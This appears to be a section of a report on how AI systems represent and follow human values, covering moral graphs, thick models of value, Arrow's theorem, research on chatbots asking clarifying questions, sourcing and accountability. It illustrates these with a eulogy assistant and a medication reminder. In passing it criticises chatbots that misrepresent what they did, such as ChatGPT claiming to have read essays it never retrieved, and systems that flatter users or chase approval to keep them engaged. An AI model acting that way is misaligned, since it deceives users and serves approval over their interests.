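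The researchers find the winning values with PageRank, an algorithm that gives an item more weight when highly ranked items point to it. Suppose one participant judges value A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A. A and D have one vote each, but with the algorithm's usual settings, D scores 0.47, A 0.34 and B 0.18. D scores higher than A because its vote comes from A, which was itself judged wiser than B.

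Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished within 15 minutes. Their answers produced a graph with 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought their own value's position was fair. "Informed Autonomy", the value that participants who had had or considered an abortion mentioned most often, rose in the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is some evidence that the method can find relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts in advance, though it comes from only one value on one question.

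Participants were about as likely to endorse cards that people had written about a different scenario as cards about their own (38.3 per cent compared with 38.2). The researchers take this to mean that the values generalise to new situations. It could also mean that the cards were vague enough to fit almost anything, which would undermine the claim that the cards are specific.

The paper's one complete interview shows that the method can lose a concern the participant started with. She began by saying that abortion was murder and that the baby felt pain and had a soul. After several questions about her faith and her own pregnancy scare, the chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which was about helping users follow their religious beliefs and didn't mention the baby. She agreed to it, but only for Christians, because she thought other religions were false. The chatbot replied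 that the card wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users, although the graph is meant to guide a model that serves everyone.

Klingefjord and colleagues think the interview uncovers the value behind an ideological slogan. But the interviewee cared about a child's life, while the card records what she attends to when she makes decisions. People who disagree about whether the fetus has a soul disagree about what is true, and describing what she attends to can neither settle that disagreement nor remove it.

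Another weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories. The researchers had instructed it to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding to good storytelling, a risk the researchers acknowledge. They also left training a model for later. One option they suggest is for annotators, or another model, to rate how well each reply fits the winning value. The rater would know exactly what to look for but would still see only the reply, which in the care home would be a kind message with a smiling photograph.

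### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), by the three researchers and many co-authors, develops the idea further. It argues for *thick models of value*, which use reasons, norms and context to describe what people care about, and contrasts them with two "thinner" approaches.

One thin approach is to rank options by preference. A ranking treats an addict's choice like any other. If a woman puts her career before her friendships, her ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or her family is pressuring her. Economists have tried to correct for this by leaving out choices that people make when they are addicted or badly informed, but Edelman and colleagues reply that a ranking can't show which choices to leave out, and that deciding this requires a view about what is good for people.

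A ranking also leaves out reasons. If one group puts free speech above moderation and another does the reverse, the rankings look like a difference in taste. The first group may think that free speech helps people find the truth, and the second that some speech threatens people's dignity. The groups can respond to each other's reasons and perhaps find a rule that both accept.

The other thin approach is to write values as ordinary text without saying what counts as a value or how values are related. Edelman and colleagues put both Constitutional AI and the Model Spec in this category. Suppose a system is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help him pass, refusing would help him learn, and explaining the concepts might do some of both. The instruction doesn't determine which kind of help counts. If the developer adds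 "but be safe" after something goes wrong, the new instruction may conflict with the old one in ways nobody predicted.

Their alternative is something like a grammar, which limits what can count as a value without choosing anyone's values. It might require that a value be part of living well and not just a means to something else, or that a norm come from a practice a community accepts. It might also require that a new value improve on an old one. Someone torn between honesty and tact, for example, might come to see both as ways of respecting the person she is talking to, which would help her decide when each should come first. If a user wanted to be healthy, an assistant built this way would ask whether she was hoping for energy and enjoyment or for a longer life, instead of just trying to improve her test results.

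The criticism of preferences is convincing, if limited, because a ranking leaves out reasons. The criticism of text is weaker, because a values card is also text that a model has to interpret. Edelman and colleagues exempt the law because it has precedents, roles and procedures for interpretation, but the Model Spec's chain of command also assigns roles and settles conflicts. The two approaches therefore seem to differ in degree. Thick models may still make mistakes easier to find, because an engineer can check which value a system applied and why. There is little evidence about this yet, and the paper describes the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

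### Descriptions instead of scores

Edelman and colleagues think a thick model needs structure that a machine can reason with. Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, focus more on context. They discuss what symbols and rituals mean to a community and which experiences people find worthwhile, which is close to what "significance" means in this report. They think large institutions have failed to support these meanings and experiences partly because they can only process numbers. For instance, a music service can record which songs someone plays, but not whether she is working or has friends over, or what she likes about a song.

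The anthropologist Clifford Geertz used "thick description" for an account that interprets behaviour in the context of a community, and "thin description" for one that only reports it. Kommers and colleagues' main example is Bronisław Malinowski's study of the Trobriand Islands, where people crossed dangerous water in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. The objects were signs of achievement and social standing, so trade figures alone would make the exchange look pointless. Malinowski could explain the voyages only by finding out what the objects meant to the traders.

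Thick description has always required trained people, so institutions couldn't use it for millions of cases. Kommers and colleagues think that language models could now do part of the work. They suggest starting from qualitative coding, a social science method. A researcher looking for signs of distress on social media might describe how enraged people use punctuation, then score each post from 0 to 3. Normally an expert has to write a new coding scheme for every study. They propose that a model write and apply a scheme suited to each situation, while human coders check a sample of the results.

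A good description could have helped the woman whose father was in the care home. Suppose that, instead of a photograph, she had received a note saying that he hadn't played cards all week and had asked twice when the game would start again. Unlike a rating of 0.91, the note would have given her something to ask about. She could have phoned him about the game, or told the staff how much it meant to him.

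But the scheme for social media posts ends in a number from 0 to 3, and if a company rewarded a system for raising that number, the problem with the photographs would return. Kommers and colleagues acknowledge that a system could end up capturing something narrow that only looks like the deeper thing it was meant to capture. They also warn that a government could use detailed descriptions of people's lives to police their thoughts. They cite evidence that people judge the same events as more or less meaningful depending on the story around them, so a system that describes people's lives may change what they find meaningful. Their position paper includes no experiment showing that models can write descriptions people would recognise as right.

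### Whose values count?

With all of these methods, someone has to decide whose values the system will learn. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) favours AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", but OpenAI writes the Spec. Moral graphs involve many more people, but all the trial's participants were American, and the researchers chose the questions. They don't know whether people in Nigeria or China would agree as readily.

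Leaving a model as it comes out of pretraining isn't neutral either. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that such a model reflects the many conflicting moral views in its training text, and that further training gradually removes these until mostly the trainers' values are left. They also admit that the text reflects an unjust society, and that cultures with strong oral traditions hardly appear in it. On their view, developers can't avoid favouring some values, so they should be open about which ones and why.

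### Does Arrow's theorem apply?

Stone and Stojnić suggest in a footnote that nobody could fairly combine people's values. They cite a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which they summarise as showing that a group's decisions about "shared values" can be inclusive and fair only if a dictator makes them.

Majority voting can fail to rank people's values because it can produce the same kind of cycle that can arise when a model has several orderings. If three people rank honesty (A), kindness (B) and freedom (C) in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer honesty to kindness, two prefer kindness to freedom, and two prefer freedom to honesty.

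Arrow proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose a rule has to turn every set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. Suppose also that the group must prefer A to B if everyone does, and that its ranking of A and B must depend only on how individuals rank those two. The only rules that meet these conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

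A developer can avoid the dictator by giving up one of the conditions, as reward models do. If raters compare every pair of replies equally often, the fitted scores rank the replies by total wins. Suppose three raters rank the replies A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Reply B wins seven comparisons, A wins six and C wins two, so B gets the highest score. Without C, A beats B three to two. Nobody is a dictator here, but the group's ranking of A and B depends on whether C is an option, which is a real defect.

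Moral graphs avoid the theorem differently, because they don't have to rank every pair of values. In the trial, the researchers left out conflicts they couldn't resolve, about 4 per cent of cases, and ignored the arrows in the one small cycle they found. They suggest that information about why people hold their values could overcome the impasse, but they don't work this out. Agreement is still possible under the theorem, which concerns rules that must work for every possible set of rankings. Actual people's rankings may be similar enough to avoid cycles.

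Many decisions don't require a group ranking, such as when an assistant leaves a personal choice to its user. Arrow's theorem matters more when a single rule has to cover everyone. In that case, it is a good reason to distrust any claim to have found *the* values of humanity, but it doesn't show that all ways of combining values are equally bad.

### Describing a value and following it

Even if people agreed on a description of what they valued, a system could reproduce it perfectly and still act differently. ChatGPT's promise of honesty to Guinzburg didn't make its explanation true. Pock and colleagues' claim that models grasp morality "in concept" is about what a model has absorbed from text, and they didn't test how any model behaves. A model's stated preferences aren't reliable evidence of how it will act either, since they can change with the wording of a question.

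A description is still useful because people can check the behaviour against it. The most informative checks are cases where the system would lose approval by following the value. A tester could give an assistant a weak essay by an anxious author and see whether it tells the author what is wrong with the essay. The tester could also give the care-home system a smiling photograph and a nurse's note that the father has been lonely since the card games stopped, and see whether it tells his daughter about the note. This test would work only because the tester, unlike the daughter, had already read the note.

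## How would these distinctions change the design of a system?

Designers can test a eulogy assistant as they would the care-home system, by giving it notes whose contents they already know. Each of the five questions about "She never let anyone eat alone" suggests a requirement for the assistant and a way to check whether it meets it. Combining these requirements is this report's own proposal. Researchers have studied some of them, but nobody has tested whether a system that met all five would serve people better than an ordinary chatbot.

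| Question | Requirement | How failure shows | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it English with its usual meaning? | Readers who take the words in their ordinary sense get the right message | Two readers act on different readings | Ask several people to say in their own words what the text tells them |
| Whom or what is it about? | The system asks when a name or pronoun could fit more than one person | A correct sentence about the wrong sister | Put two plausible candidates in the notes and see whether the system asks |
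| Is there evidence for it? | Each factual claim has a source, and the system marks or omits what it can't support | A sentence that nothing in the notes supports | Delete a note and see whether the claim that relied on it disappears |
| Who answers for it? | A named person or company adopts the text | A reader with a complaint has nobody to take it to | Plant an error and time how long a reader takes to reach someone who can correct it |
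| Does it matter, and to whom? | The people concerned decide what is worth saying | A fluent text that the family doesn't recognise | Ask the user a month later which choices were his |

Stone and Stojnić doubt that theories of meaning give designers much useful advice. A designer who believes that pronouns refer only through a speaker's intentions, and that chatbots have no intentions, might ban chatbots from using pronouns. Stone and Stojnić test this idea on an excuse ChatGPT gave Amanda Guinzburg, that it hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram "because I never saw them". Replacing "them" gives "because I never saw specific references like Madonna or Instagram", which is longer and just as bad.

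This objection mostly doesn't apply to the tests in the table, because they concern what readers understand and what a system does. Their results would be the same whether or not Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a chatbot's sentences are meaningless, so passing the tests wouldn't settle that dispute.

### Asking before answering

An assistant that can't tell which woman "she" refers to should ask. Checking that both sides mean the same thing is part of communicative grounding. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared how often people and models do this. The researchers took 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they had GPT-3.5 write one at the same point. They then counted clarifying questions,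 follow-up questions and brief acknowledgements such as "I see". GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5 per cent less likely to contain one of these. In the emotional support conversations, people asked a clarifying question in about 3 per cent of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

Fine-tuning may be part of the cause. The researchers trained an open model, Mistral 7B, on comparisons between answers, and the longer they trained it, the less the placement of its questions and acknowledgements matched people's. In those comparisons, 13.8 per cent of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. A judge who sees only one reply has little reason to reward a question that becomes useful two replies later.

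GPT-3.5 is out of date, but in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues found a similar pattern in records of people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users clarified something in 6 per cent of their turns and the chatbots in 2 per cent, and users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots. The chatbots supplied more than the user had asked for in 45 per cent of their turns. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of their turns, compared with 3 per cent in a set of conversations where a person played the assistant. Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In the ChatGPT records, the chance that a user would try to correct one was 12 per cent at the start of a conversation, but 30 per cent if the user had done so in their previous message.

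But the people who played the assistant also asked for clarification in only 2 per cent of their turns. Their tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests designers shouldn't aim for a particular number of questions. It matters more whether the questions come where someone needs them.

To test this, Shaikh and colleagues collected 1,740 opening messages. Some were clear, and others called for a question, such as "I need to remove a heart", which could come from a surgeon or a web designer. Leading models of the time responded appropriately to 23 per cent of the messages, while guessing would have achieved 33 per cent. They were right 96 per cent of the time when no question was necessary and about 2 per cent when one was. The researchers had chosen the messages using networks trained to predict from an opening message whether the user would run into trouble. As a remedy,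 they used one of these networks to decide when to instruct the model to ask a question. This raised the score of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to 54 per cent. The test favours this remedy, though, because networks of the same kind had selected the messages.

A blanket instruction to ask more questions works less well. In the earlier study, Shaikh and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 such an instruction, and the share of its emotional support messages with follow-up questions rose from 11 to 42 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for people. The model asked few clarifying questions, and they matched the places where people asked them slightly less often than chance would predict.

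Models often fail to ask for clarification even when they can tell that a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each one was ambiguous, but none asked for clarification more than about 5 per cent of the time when simply given the questions. The recognition figures may overstate the models' ability, because several models also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. The most useful result for designers is that models asked even less often when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages. An assistant with a folder of family letters might therefore be more likely to guess which sister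 a story is about instead of asking.

Somewhat newer models differ widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a test in which three models each completed 100 sessions of office tasks with missing details and could ask the user about them. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43 per cent of the way through GPT-5.2's sessions and halfway through Claude's, by which time a lot of work may depend on a wrong guess. The latest models may do better.

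Training can make a system better at deciding whether to ask for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask in 84 per cent of all cases. But *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that two small models answering financial questions quickly learned when to ask and still had trouble answering well afterwards. A test of the eulogy assistant should therefore continue until the assistant produces a final text.

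Questions also take up people's time. If *p* is the chance that a question prevents a mistake, *L* is the cost of the mistake and *c* is the cost of answering, then asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose it takes the son half a minute to answer and ten minutes to repair a draft about the wrong sister. Asking then saves him time on average if it has more than a 5 per cent chance of preventing the mistake. Additional questions are usually less likely to prevent a mistake. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks with simulated users, warns that too many questions waste people's effort and fill the model's context with irrelevant information.

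### Sources and "I don't know"

The system should attach a source to each claim, so that the son can see which of his notes each sentence of the draft is based on. A link at the end of an answer doesn't meet the requirement for evidence, since Air Canada's chatbot linked to the very page that contradicted it. Developers can automate part of the checking. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers checked candidate answers claim by claim before using them as a standard of comparison in training.

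A system can also cite a note that had no influence on what it wrote, and the deletion test helps detect this. Suppose the son's notes say that his mother once sat with a new girl at lunch. The tester deletes that note and reruns the assistant several times, because it picks tokens partly at random. If the drafts still praise her for keeping people company at meals, the sentence probably comes more from the usual content of eulogies than from the note.

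When there is no source, the system should reply that it doesn't know. To measure how often a model guesses instead, testers can take the questions it didn't answer correctly and calculate the share it answered wrongly rather than declined.

This guessing rate matters to users. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first has a guessing rate of 60 per cent, so it gives 24 wrong answers and declines to answer 16 times. More than a quarter of its answers are wrong. The second has a rate of 10 per cent, so it gives four wrong answers, or about 6 per cent of its answers. But the rate can't be the only standard, because a system that never answered anything would score zero, the best possible rate.

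A low guessing rate on factual questions also doesn't guarantee a truthful eulogy. A model might answer "I don't know" when asked where the son's mother ate lunch, but still write "She never let anyone eat alone" because the request for a eulogy didn't include that question. The son needs the assistant to mark unsupported claims in the eulogy, so testers should check for that directly.

### Someone to answer for the text

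No one answers for a text unless a person or company has adopted it. Accepting terms of use when opening an account isn't enough, because the user hasn't seen the text yet. The son can adopt a eulogy by reading the final version and approving it under his own name. He can vouch for his memories of his mother, but not for a claim about the history of school meals that he can't check. The assistant should therefore leave such claims out or show him a source he can judge. When a company's chatbot answers questions about the company's own services, the company is the natural one to adopt them, as the tribunal decided in Jake Moffatt's case.

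A disclosure should include what readers would want to know. If it is true, "Written by her son from his own memories, with drafts by an AI assistant" gives the aunt much more information than "AI-generated". But she may still think less of the piece, since readers in the label experiments lowered their ratings of a story as much when a person had written it with AI as when AI had written it alone. This gives users a reason not to mention the assistant. A private record of which sentences the son wrote, kept or changed would at least let him answer honestly if his aunt asked.

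Users also need an accurate description of what the system does. Stone and Stojnić suggest that ChatGPT could have offered to summarise the statistical patterns that distinguish Guinzburg's writing from other text on the internet, instead of promising to read her essays like an editor. Even that offer would have misled her, because ChatGPT hadn't retrieved the essays.

### Who decides what matters?

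In *Designing AI tools that support critical thinking*, Vaughn Tan argues that chat interfaces make people think they are talking to something that can judge what is valuable. He calls deciding what matters and what is worth pursuing "meaningmaking", and thinks it should be left to people. *Meaningmaking*, a summary of his writings, lists four forms of it: deciding that something is good or bad, deciding that it is worth doing, ranking one thing above another, and rejecting an earlier judgement of value. A person who asks ChatGPT to summarise a long text in 140 characters still has to decide which points matter, whether the tone is right, and whether each attempt is good enough.

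Tan tested a way of dividing work between students and an AI tool. He gave first-year undergraduates a paper worksheet that imitated a different kind of AI tool. They had to make the value judgements themselves, over several rounds, and write down which other tasks an AI tool could help with. Tan reports that their vague proposals became sharp arguments in two hours. This is encouraging, but most students would improve an argument by revising it for two hours. In his summary, Tan mentions no comparison group that spent the same time without the worksheet, and no measure of how sharp the arguments became.

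Tan (2025), in *Confidence Interval*, describes a later version with real AI support, which is meant to take 15 minutes. The AI serves only as a "Socratic mirror", questioning the user's reasoning and leaving value judgements to the user. Of 44 testers from educational institutions, more than 95 per cent wanted their institution to provide the tool. According to feedback from students and instructors, it saved about 45 minutes per student for students and 60 for instructors. These figures show that people liked the tool, but not that they reasoned better than they would have with an ordinary chatbot. CoSN's *Beyond ChatGPT* describes a more relevant study of 90 students. Those who used Script & Shift, a writing tool that helps students develop their ideas without writing the text for them, showed stronger critical thinking than those who used ChatGPT or no AI. That supports the general approach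 but not Tan's worksheet in particular.

The opposing view is that models can evaluate well enough to take over some of this work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes using a judge model, calibrated with people's preferences, to compare answers to 455 open-ended prompts. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, 2026) reports that a language model analysed arguments about as well as people on two standard datasets, which goes against any claim that only people can assess a text. Yet Hugenroth's writing tool still leaves the assessment to the user. Its chatbot has information about which of the user's arguments are weak but is designed to withhold it, so that the user has to find out.

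Tan's claim is more convincing if it is about authority rather than ability. The son is deciding what he wants to say about his mother, and a correct prediction of what other people would like can't make that decision for him. This would still be true if models became better critics than people. If Tan means that models can't make useful evaluations, the claim is doubtful, because a judge calibrated on people's preferences could probably predict which of two eulogies most mourners would like better.

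But designers can't completely separate the two kinds of work. Even a rough draft puts some memories first and leaves others out, which is already a judgement about what mattered in someone's life. It is more realistic to require the assistant to make such choices visible and easy to reverse. That is also why the table includes a question about who made the choices, which readers couldn't learn from even a detailed list of the son's values.

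### Design for care

In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) wants designers to consider how a tool affects its user's capacity to care. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has warned of "human enfeeblement", in which people hand so much work over to machines that they lose the knowledge to run their own civilisation. Rousse thinks the greater danger is that people will stop being involved in anything that matters to them. Like Haugeland, he draws on Heidegger, but he treats care as a set of four skills that people lose if they don't practise them. He proposes a question about each skill.

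| Skill | Rousse's question about a system | How a eulogy assistant could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Receptivity: being moved by something that calls for attention | Does it widen or narrow what can move the user? | It offers a menu of virtues before the son has remembered anything |
| Articulation: putting a vague concern into words | Does it support the user's own effort or replace it? | It writes a finished tribute from his mother's job title |
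| Commitment under uncertainty: taking a stand without guarantees | Does it clarify the choice or turn it into a recommendation? | It tells him which version is best |
| Coordination: making and keeping commitments with others | Does it strengthen requests, promises and repairs between people, or bypass them? | It fills a gap that a call to his aunt could have filled |

Rousse reports no trial. He argues that letting AI draft our messages cuts us off from the process that turns a vague concern into a real commitment, but this is open to dispute. The son could miss that process if he accepted the first draft. But people often find out what they think by rejecting someone else's wording, and a bad sentence about his mother might prompt him to write a better one. Rousse also acknowledges that care in his sense is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their operations too. A system could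 therefore do well on all four questions while helping someone pursue a terrible project.

### Faults that accuracy wouldn't cure

A chatbot can treat people badly without saying anything false. Stone and Stojnić warn that "we're not going to have good chatbots merely by making them speak the truth." ChatGPT offered to help with Guinzburg's letter, and they compare that offer to slot machines and to the running counts of reactions on social media.

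A eulogy assistant could get every fact right, cite every note and still have this fault. It might call each of the son's memories beautiful, then offer to write a poem, the thank-you cards and a tribute for the first anniversary. The offers would be genuine, and he might accept some of them. A tester could count the unrequested offers and check whether the assistant's praise for a memory depends on what the memory is. It would also help to know whether the company counts minutes of use as success, since that would give its developers a reason to keep him talking.

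### The eulogy, from first question to final text

The son opens the assistant two evenings before the funeral and types in his mother's name, her dates, her job and a few anecdotes. An ordinary chatbot would probably reply with a complete eulogy. This one first asks how long he will speak and who will be there, then what he remembers her doing in the canteen that other people didn't. He writes that she once crossed the room to sit with a new girl.

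Steels distinguishes several levels of meaning in a scene. The first step is to identify who is there and what they are doing, and further steps are needed to work out what they want and how they are related. The son has described what happened, so the assistant asks why he thinks she did it. He remembers her saying that she changed schools at nine and ate by herself for a whole term. He hadn't thought of this when he wrote his notes.

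In another of his anecdotes, which directly follows one about his aunt, he says only that "she" gave a crying boy her pudding. The assistant asks which sister he means. It was his aunt, so he leaves the story out.

The assistant then drafts three short versions of the passage about the canteen, each with the relevant notes beside it, and doesn't say which is best. One version contains "She never let anyone eat alone." The assistant marks "never" and "anyone", because the son has described only one occasion. He could cut the sentence or weaken it, but he phones his aunt, who tells him that her sister did this for years. He rejects all three versions and writes:

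"When she was nine, she ate alone for a whole term. If she saw a child eating alone in the canteen, she went and sat down."

The assistant shows him the full text again and asks him to read it aloud before he approves it. Once he approves it, he is responsible for what the text says about his mother, while the company is responsible for how the assistant works, including whether the notes beside each sentence were really his. The assistant saves the record of his choices for him and doesn't offer to write anything else.

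All this might take half an hour, while an ordinary chatbot could write a eulogy in under a minute. Some people will find the extra time worthwhile, but others will be exhausted and busy arranging the funeral, and will just want a decent text. A designer who made everyone answer the questions would be deciding for them how to spend their time. The assistant should therefore let the son skip the questions, but still mark anything in the eulogy that his notes don't support. An experiment could randomly assign volunteers to write and deliver a eulogy with this assistant or an ordinary one, then ask relatives to identify false statements and the volunteers to say which parts felt like their own.

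### A medication reminder

The same five questions lead to a very different design for a medication reminder. In this invented case, a 74-year-old woman gets a message on her phone every evening telling her to take a blood pressure tablet.

The message to the patient has to be hard to misread. "Take two tablets daily" could mean two at once or one in the morning and one at night, so the message says "Take one tablet now." Her husband also takes blood pressure tablets, and the boxes are in the same drawer, so the message gives the name on her box. The dose comes from her current prescription, so if the doctor changes it on Tuesday, that evening's message has to change too. If the system can't reach the record, it tells her so and gives her the pharmacy's number, because it shouldn't guess the dose, and saying nothing might lead her to miss one. Every message includes the pharmacy's name, so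 she knows who is responsible for a mistake.

It matters a great deal where the dose came from, but hardly at all who or what wrote the sentence. She isn't looking for evidence that somebody was thinking of her, and she would lose nothing by learning that a program wrote it. A fixed template would be better than a language model, since varying the wording adds some risk and no benefit.

Most of Rousse's concerns don't apply either, since nobody needs to practise articulating a reminder. But one evening she replies that the tablets make her dizzy and she would like to skip tonight's because she is singing in a choir. Whether the tablets are worth the dizziness is partly a judgement about her own life, but someone qualified should assess the medical risk. The system should put her in touch with the pharmacist without approving her plan or lecturing her.

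Extra questions would do more harm here than in the eulogy. If the system asked her to confirm the name and dose every evening, at 20 seconds each time, she would spend about two hours a year on answers that almost never changed anything. She would probably also start confirming without looking. The system should ask only at setup and when the prescription changes. Testers can change the dose in the record, or add her husband's prescription to the same account, and check the next message. The company should judge the reminder by whether she takes the right tablets, even if she never spends more than five seconds looking at it.
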